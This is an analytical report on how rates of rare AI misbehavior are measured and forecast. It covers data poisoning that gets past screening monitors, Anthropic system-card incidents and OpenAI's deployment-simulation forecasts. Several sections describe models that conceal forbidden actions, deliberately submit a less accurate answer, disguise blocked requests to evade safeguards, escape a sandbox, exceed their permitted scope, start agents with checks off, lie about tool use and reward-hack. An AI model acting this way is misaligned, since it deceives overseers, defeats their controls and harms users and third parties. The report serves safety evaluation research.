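The effect depended on the type of clean data. Replacing the ordinary answers with general instructions reduced the misaligned share from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with math problems reduced it to 6.0%. In the German experiment, using only general instructions as the clean data eliminated the effect. A developer's ordinary data can therefore strengthen a poison when it closely resembles the poisoned examples, but most unrelated data will not.

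Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and mostly trained adapters rather than all the weights. When they trained all of Gemma's weights, the backdoor appeared but usually vanished later in the run. They did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models, so the size of the danger for commercial models is unknown.

### Training data that passes screening

Many developers screen training data to remove examples of unwanted behavior. They usually judge each example separately, so they can miss effects that come from a combination of examples, like those in the dilution experiments.

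Filtering training data can fail even without an attacker. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that a version of Google's Gemini had picked up in supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the training answers removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts did not. They attribute the traits largely to unexpected transfer from the model that wrote the original answers, but do not know which examples or features are responsible.

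*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a Claude model could write examples that would misalign a small research model after fine-tuning but still get past a monitor resembling the ones Anthropic uses. Claude could practice against the monitor and eventually succeeded, usually by disguising the misbehavior as fiction or role-play.

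A monitor's average catch rate is a poor measure of its strength against an attacker who can keep trying. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once in 500 independent attempts, and one who learned from the failures would probably need fewer.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues deliberately favored the attacker. A real attacker might not have access to the monitor, and Anthropic uses screening as one of several defenses, so the experiment does not measure how likely such an attack is to succeed against a commercial model. Developers can use its examples of harmful data that looked harmless to test and improve their monitors.

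## Rare rule-breaking and concealment reported by Anthropic

Researchers planted the misbehavior in those experiments, but developers also find misbehavior that nobody planted when they monitor their own models at work, usually at very low rates. Anthropic publishes some of these rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, reports that earlier versions of the model sometimes took actions they seemed to recognize as forbidden and then tried to conceal them. This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions.

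### Incidents in early versions of Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was much better than earlier Claude models at programming and at exploiting security flaws, so Anthropic released it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's staff had used early versions since 24 February. During this internal use, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions.

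The card describes three cases of concealment. In one, the model accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation problem by a prohibited method. It then worked out its own answer and reasoned that the one it submitted should not be too accurate. In another, it found a way to edit files without permission and kept the changes out of the version history. In the third, a safeguard stopped it from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate but then disguised the same request, which a second safeguard blocked.

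Other incidents were reckless but not secretive. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped similar jobs belonging to every user. In a test, a simulated user told it to escape from a sandbox (an isolated computer) and message the researcher in charge. It escaped and sent the researcher an email, which he or she was not expecting. Without being asked, the model also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

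Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before its first wide internal release, but found the most concerning behavior only later, by monitoring the model's use. The review's automated tests could not easily imitate very long working sessions, and finding rare behavior takes many transcripts. For the concealment cases, researchers also examined the model's internal activity and found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous.

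Anthropic reports several rates for Mythos Preview, mostly for earlier versions, and the rates have different denominators. A completion is one stretch of model output. A transcript records a whole session and usually contains many completions. A training episode is one attempt at a task during reinforcement learning. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent.

| Behavior | Reported rate | Counted per |
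|---|---|---|
| Concealing an action the model seemed to know was forbidden | below 0.001% | interaction |
| Clear cover-ups found by automated monitoring | below 0.0001% | Claude Code transcript |
| Trying to get around restrictions | below 0.01% | completion |
| Clear dishonesty | below 0.0002% | completion |
| Unauthorized transfer of data | below 0.0002% | completion |
| Trying to reach the internet despite restrictions | about 0.05% | training episode |
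| Gaining more access than the task allowed | about 0.2% | training episode |

A rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per completion or per session. Suppose a session has 100 completions and 0.01% of completions are part of an attempt to get around a restriction. If each attempt takes one completion, about 1% of sessions will include an attempt. If each attempt spans ten completions, only about 0.1% will. The rates for use outside training are also upper bounds, so the true values could be much lower.

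Anthropic changed the model's training several times with these incidents in mind. It found no clear cover-ups by the final version, although that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. But finding no cover-ups is weak evidence of improvement when they were already rare. If earlier versions covered something up in one transcript per million, the rule of three implies that Anthropic would need about 3 million transcripts from the final version, all without a cover-up, to be confident that the rate had fallen.

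### A lower failure rate with a higher risk

Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date on essentially every dimension it can measure, and "exceptionally well aligned in its average-case behavior". In tests, it behaved deceptively less than half as often as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released.

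Anthropic explains how both can be true by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and its methods are harder for users to follow. People also tend to give it more freedom and supervise it less.

The argument is easier to assess with the factors written out:

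expected harm = number of tasks × rate of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the card, similarly separates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful from how likely the attempt is to succeed. It estimates the first from evidence about alignment and the second from evidence about monitoring and security. Better alignment lowers the rate of attempts, but greater capability can raise both the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm it causes.

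The next table compares two imaginary models.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rate of harmful attempts | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Harmful attempts | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 50% |
| Successful attempts | 5 | 5 |
| Harm per success | 1 unit | 20 units |
| Expected harm | 5 units | 100 units |

The newer model fails a tenth as often, but its expected harm is 20 times as high. Its greater chance of success fully offsets its lower failure rate, so the 20-fold increase comes from the greater harm per success. If people also gave it five times as many tasks, its expected harm would reach 500 units.

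The evidence of Mythos Preview's greater capability is strong. External testers reported that it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, which no other leading model had done. The harm per incident is much harder to estimate, so the claim that this model posed the greatest risk is a judgment. Anthropic still considered the overall risk very low.

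Anthropic attributes the additional risk to capability and new uses, not to worse alignment. This explanation may be only partly right, because Anthropic's behavioral tests poorly covered the long sessions in which the incidents occurred. In one external test, models had to continue a research project in which an AI had already begun small acts of sabotage. An early version of Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. Some harmful tendencies may therefore have been stronger in Mythos Preview even though its average scores were better.

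Deployers can limit some of these factors whatever the model's failure rate. Anthropic, for example, urged its partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm.

### Figures for later models

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Their *System Card* (2026) ranks Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment tests. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for users, and in one case it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

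Claude Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic found such behavior in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and called the rate comparable to that of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, also reports a rate below 0.01%, for a somewhat different set of incidents. The model had worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it had started other agents with their permission checks turned off.

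The 0.001% figure for Mythos Preview is for concealment per interaction, while the 0.01% ceiling is for evading restrictions per completion, so the two do not show a tenfold deterioration. The closest match in the April card is the rate of evading restrictions, which was also below 0.01% of completions. Even that comparison cannot reveal a trend, because rates of 0.009% and 0.0001% would both be reported as below 0.01%. The monitors and the monitored work may also have changed between models.

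Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment by one level, from very low for Mythos 5 to low for Mythos 5.1, although the rate per completion alone gave no reason for concern. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after its internal evaluations failed to catch serious incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The misalignment risk rating remained "low", which Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. This rating cannot be added to the series of incident rates. The 43% that cheema (2026) quotes from the 5.2 card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* cannot be added either, because it is the share of audit transcripts in which recognizing a test seemed to influence the model's choices.

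### Conversations with no opportunity to deceive

Most conversations give a model nothing to conceal. Someone who asks for a recipe or a corrected spreadsheet formula adds one to the denominator of a concealment rate but almost never adds to the numerator. If deception occurs only when there is an opportunity, then

rate per interaction = share of interactions with an opportunity × rate when there is an opportunity

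Suppose a model deceives in 0.001% of interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 offers an opportunity to deceive, the model deceives in 1% of those cases. If only one in 10,000 does, it deceives in 10% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that the rate of cover-ups may be higher in settings where the possibility of one is more salient. It also reports that the model most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked the access its task required or when a fault blocked its work. A team whose systems often block the model could therefore see many more attempts than the average suggests.

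Two sets of cybersecurity tests show how much the denominator matters. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The models in both sets of tests ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

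| Cases searched | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs with internet access | 9 runs out of 43 | 21% |
| Cybersecurity transcripts in which internet access seemed possible | 3 incidents in about 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search of evaluations, training and other logs | 4 incidents in about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

Anthropic's two searches found largely the same incidents, but the rate from the wider search is about 2,500 times lower. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or 2%, showed enough signs of internet access for a closer review. Searching so widely was a sensible way to find any remaining incidents, but dividing four by 481 million gives a rate that is nearly useless for predicting how a model behaves in a hacking exercise. The 21% figure comes from a single type of task, so it would greatly exaggerate the risk in everyday use.

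Rates also differ between groups of users. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to judge about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In a public collection, 1.9% of sessions included a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission. Among sessions from Zhang's own organization, Transluce, the rate rounded to 0.0%. The average across both groups, about 1.1%, is not close to either group's rate. The models also differed between the groups, so differences in the users' work may not explain the whole gap.

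A diluted rate can predict the total number of incidents if the mix of conversations stays the same, but it will be too low for settings with more opportunities to deceive.

### Incidents that monitors miss

Anthropic can count only the incidents it detects. Its main monitoring system for Mythos Preview used an earlier Claude model to read records of internal use after the fact. One monitor read the model's output, while another also read the prompts but covered only a sample of the traffic. Filters then removed common false alarms and selected the most concerning sessions. Anthropic says researchers read about 50 of these sessions a week.

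The output monitor flagged 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. At that rate, a week with a million completions would produce 12,000 flags, so the filters had to discard nearly all of them before human review. In tests, the monitor flagged 96% of stealthy sabotage attempts and 72% of artificial examples of misaligned reasoning.

Ordinary gaps in detection are easy to correct for. If monitors covered 80% of completions and caught 72% of the incidents in them, they would find 58% of all incidents, and the true rate would be about 1.7 times the reported one. This correction works only if the missed incidents resemble the detected ones, which is doubtful for concealment because the most successful cases are the hardest to detect.

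Suppose two models each try to conceal something 100 times in a million completions. If the first succeeds in 10% of its attempts and the second in 90%, monitors will find 90 cases for the first and 10 for the second. The second model's reported rate is one-ninth of the first's, even though it tries just as often and deceives people more successfully. Anthropic thinks the monitor that reads prompts probably has a high true detection rate, but warns that some strategies could make that rate very low if a model knew about them.

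Newer models may be better at avoiding detection. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks unnoticed, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to monitor. A falling rate of detected concealment could therefore mean that a model conceals less or that it conceals better. To tell which, a developer needs evidence of how well the monitors work against that model.

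Using several detection methods helps because they have different weaknesses. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to insert bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed this model, but the monitoring system detected its harmful behavior. In the cybersecurity investigation, the first search missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. Anthropic found them while gathering material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

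### Trivial lies and serious ones

A misbehavior rate counts trivial and serious incidents equally, so it can fall sharply while the total harm hardly changes. Suppose a model tells 99 trivial lies that do 1 unit of harm each and one serious lie that does 10,000. Training that eliminates the trivial lies would cut the rate by 99% but the total harm by only about 1%.

Many of the incidents behind Anthropic's figures did little damage. Monitoring detected attempts by Mythos Preview to get around restrictions, but these were never subtle and often failed. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further problems, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considered these significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents, so counting the two groups together would give a poorer estimate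 of the risk.

Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting severity separately. Zhang first recorded whether a behavior was present in a session, then marked it as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code directly into use. This measure is still coarse, because a blatant but harmless case and an irreversible one can both count as severe. It also cannot estimate the harm from a type of incident that has not yet happened.

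### Evidence from a low rate

A very low rate is still strong evidence against frequent deception if the monitoring is close. If Mythos Preview had been clearly dishonest in 1% of completions, a million monitored completions would contain 10,000 cases. The reported rate was below 0.0002%, so the monitors would have found no more than two of those cases and missed at least 99.98%. That is very hard to reconcile with detection rates of 72% or more in tests, unless the model could avoid detection almost perfectly. The evidence also comes from real work, so the model's ability to recognize tests matters less.

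Similarly, a model that pursued a hidden goal in most of its work would have many chances to reveal it, and Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception when it monitored Mythos Preview. Misalignment that appears only in unusual circumstances is much harder to rule out. Anthropic notes that such a model might behave well in nearly every test, and that if a model sabotaged important research, most of the harm could come from a few rare opportunities. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic therefore argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, whereas for misalignment that depends on context, it argues that the expected harm is low.

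Most of the known incidents also served the user's task. After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that early versions of Mythos Preview had been trying to finish their assigned work by unacceptable means, and its later cards describe the monitored incidents in similar terms. This makes it less likely that separate incidents were steps in a larger plan. It also means developers can look for such failures by giving a model tasks it cannot finish within the rules.

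A model can do serious harm while trying to complete a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the cybersecurity incidents partly to security failures, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

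## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior from replayed conversations

Anthropic calculated its rates from models that people were already using, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs them in advance. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published a method of forecasting such rates, which they call deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They tested it on conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that average rates can forecast common failures.

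### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps.

1. The researchers choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Another language model grades every reply for each known kind of misbehavior. The share of replies that show a behavior is the forecast of its rate, so 50 cases in 200,000 replies give a forecast of 25 per 100,000. The researchers then freeze the forecasts and the grading instructions.
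5. After the release, they grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The prompts come from users, and the mix is roughly what the new model will encounter. Even if all the failures occur in one unusual kind of conversation, that kind should be about as common in a large random sample as in real use.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They left out business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe ordinary chat.

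The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The published forecasts are the later ones, so they were not made entirely before release.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, such a forecast would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the three later models, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

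The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. Based on the published rates, the simulation's correlation for GPT-5.4 alone is about 0.88, while reusing the rates observed for GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87.

The next table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
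|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Predicting whether a behavior will become more or less common is a harder test, and more useful to a developer. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI already used in its safety reports. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

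Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model scored zero, so the test could not predict any change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. When small changes are included too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation still did better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline percentages.

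Unsafe behavior on difficult prompts can change in the opposite direction from unsafe behavior in real use, because those prompts cover only a narrow part of what users ask. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe replies to challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate of unsafe replies on this topic in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

### Assuming that nothing changes

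The researchers' main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. The results did not support it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66; support usually requires a value below 0.05).

The score measures how surprising the outcome is to someone who believes the forecast. For a forecast rate p and K cases in N replies, it is

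K log(1/p) + (N − K) log(1/(1 − p))

divided by N, and a lower score is better. Errors on common behaviors affect this score most, so a few categories largely determine the average. The simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools. If the researchers had not tracked fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. Without lying about tools, it would have done much worse. The overall result is therefore weak evidence about how the two methods compare in a typical category.

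The simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer cannot use this pattern to choose between the methods, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. But assuming no change can never predict an increase, while the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. The simulation also wrongly predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, when they became more common.

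### The calculator-hacking forecast

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web-browsing tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2. In 700,000 replies, those rates correspond to about 12 and 246 cases, a difference far too large to be chance. The forecast implied a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate rose. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate too low by a factor of about 3, while the forecast was too low by a factor of about 21.

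A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed since the sample was taken, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, apparently including this one. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

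The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected. This may have especially affected calculator hacking, because it can occur only when the model uses a tool.

The same method would have discovered calculator hacking, the only new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Their automated audit flagged it when they retrospectively simulated the release of GPT-5.1. But the behavior was fairly common in that model, so this success is little evidence that the audit would find a rarer problem.

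Realistic tools are harder to provide for programming agents, which may change files and make hundreds of tool calls in a session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI staff. They gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the judge did so 11.6% of the time.

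### Tests that models recognize

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. To measure this, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about oversight.

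| Source of the record | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Across the traditional tests, GPT-5.2 recognized between 98.9% and 100% of the records as tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

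The 26.8% figure for scheming is an average over 15 very different tests. The model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test in eight of them, but did so 43.7% of the time in a test about sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied more than half of the records.

If recognizing a test changes how a model behaves, the average from the test is biased. Let a be the share of cases in which the model believes it is in a test. Its measured failure rate is then

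a × (failure rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when it does not)

Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 1% of the others. If it classifies every test correctly, its measured failure rate is 0.1%. If it also misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, its failure rate in deployment is about 0.96%, nearly ten times as high. Running more tests would only make the 0.1% estimate more precise.

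This example assumes that the model acts on its ability to recognize tests. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but in most of them it did not mention an alignment test in its reasoning. The size of the bias therefore depends on what the model considers during the task. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

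The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved safely less often in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. A developer therefore cannot correct a test average by assuming that models always behave better when they recognize a test.

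### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers usually cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

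*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use. The older conversations could not have contained this behavior, so it must have come from the new model. But forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehavior associated with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations used had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

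Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers. Eleven also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that creates artificial scenarios to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This could mean that a model's behavior in ordinary chat predicts its behavior in high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that common failures such as invented facts or poor judgment about when to refuse may largely determine Petri's average scores. In that case, the agreement would provide little evidence about the rare failures that Petri was designed to find.

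### A failure in one of 10 million conversations

Random sampling works well for common failures, but it needs enormous samples to find rare ones. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it does not appear in a simulation of 1 million is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.905

or about 90%. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each of them had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 120 times a week.

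If a million simulated conversations produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per million, by the rule of three. At the same volume of use, that rate would mean up to 3,600 failures a week. To have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-10-million failure at least once, the researchers would need about 30 million conversations, more than 20 times as many as they used in the whole study.

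The audit for new kinds of misbehavior has a higher threshold, because a pattern is only noticeable across several examples. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find anything that appeared at least 10 times in 700,000 real conversations. A behavior with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times, so they could rule out new behaviors at least this common with reasonable confidence. A behavior just below this rate could still occur about 34,000 times in 1.2 billion weekly conversations.

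To fix this, they propose sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of conversations concern a risky subject, and the one-in-10-million failure happens only in those. Its rate among them is 1 in 100,000, so a simulation of 1 million risky conversations should contain about 10 failures, while 1 million ordinary conversations would probably contain none. Multiplying the measured rate by 1% then gives a usable estimate of the overall rate, 1 in 10 million.

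The estimate depends on knowing where the failures are, so if half of them occur outside the risky conversations, it will be too low by half. The researchers could guard against this by sampling 900,000 risky conversations and 100,000 from the rest. But even if none of the 100,000 contained a failure, the upper bound on the rate among them would be 3 in 100,000, 300 times the rate they were trying to measure. Sampling risky conversations more heavily helps find failures where researchers already suspect them, but it gives much weaker assurance about everything else. OpenAI's *Research and Releases* page describes a tool called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select conversations that are especially useful for safety testing. Other researchers have developed ways to estimate the probability of failures that no test has yet produced.

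Replayed conversations do not help forecast a new model's failures in situations that the old conversations do not contain. People may give a more capable model tasks that they never gave its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks revealed new failures that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access.

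Williams and colleagues therefore recommend deployment simulation as a supplement to tests that deliberately look for rare and severe failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) listed deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing.

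## Forecasting and estimating failures too rare to observe

A test that only counts failures will usually return zero whether the failure rate is one in a billion or one in a trillion. To learn more, some researchers measure how close each test query came to producing a failure, then extrapolate to the larger number of queries in deployment. Others estimate the probability of a specific rare output by changing which inputs they sample or by using the model's internal values.

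### How close each query comes to a failure

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply shows the behavior. For a specific harmful reply, they can calculate this without sampling by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, as researchers do when they test whether a model has memorized a book. They can therefore measure a one-in-a-million chance even when no sampled reply shows the behavior.

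They use elicitation probabilities to forecast three risks for a deployment of n queries:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure if the model replies once to each of the n queries.

All three depend heavily on the few most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a reasonable estimate of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) has to be extrapolated.

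### Why the tail is nearly a straight line

To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%, and it rises without limit as the probability approaches 1. Any extrapolated score therefore converts back into a valid probability, whereas a line drawn through the probabilities themselves could rise above 1.

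Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, explains why a straight line might fit the highest scores. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three kinds of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which

P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β)

Here μ sets the location of the distribution and β sets its spread. When x is large, ε is small, so the chance that the maximum exceeds x, 1 − exp(−ε), is approximately ε. The logarithm of ε is −(x − μ)/β, which decreases linearly as x increases.

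The same holds for single queries. The maximum of k draws exceeds a very high score about k times as often as one draw does, so switching from maxima to single queries lowers the line by log k but leaves its slope unchanged. Let S(ψ) be the survival function, the share of queries that score above ψ. In the tail,

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. At the score that only one query in n exceeds, S is 1/n, so −log n = aψ + b. Solving for the score gives

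ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and Q(n) = exp(−e^(−ψ(n))) converts it back into a probability. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign of b reversed.) Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Extreme value theory does not guarantee a Gumbel distribution, and the line would bend under the other two distributions it allows. Jones and colleagues argue for a straight line by analogy with training, where a model's average loss follows a power law in the amount of optimization. Drawing more queries and keeping the most dangerous one is also a form of optimization, so they expect −log p for that query to follow a power law in n. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but only experiments can show how well it fits.

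### From 1,000 test queries to 100,000

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that 1% have elicitation probabilities above one in a million and 0.1% have probabilities above one in 10,000. For simplicity, the line in this example goes through these two points instead of being fitted to the ten highest scores.

The scores are −2.626 and −2.220, and the logarithms of the shares are −4.605 and −6.908. The line through these points has coefficients a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.5, so the formula gives a score of −1.41, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%.

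| Number of queries, n | Source | Score | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Test | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | Test | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | Forecast | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | Forecast | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | Forecast | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces −log p by a third, where p is the probability that the most dangerous query produces a failure on a single attempt. The most dangerous query in the test would probably need thousands of attempts to produce a failure. In the deployment, someone who sends the most dangerous query 100 times has about an 81% chance of seeing one.

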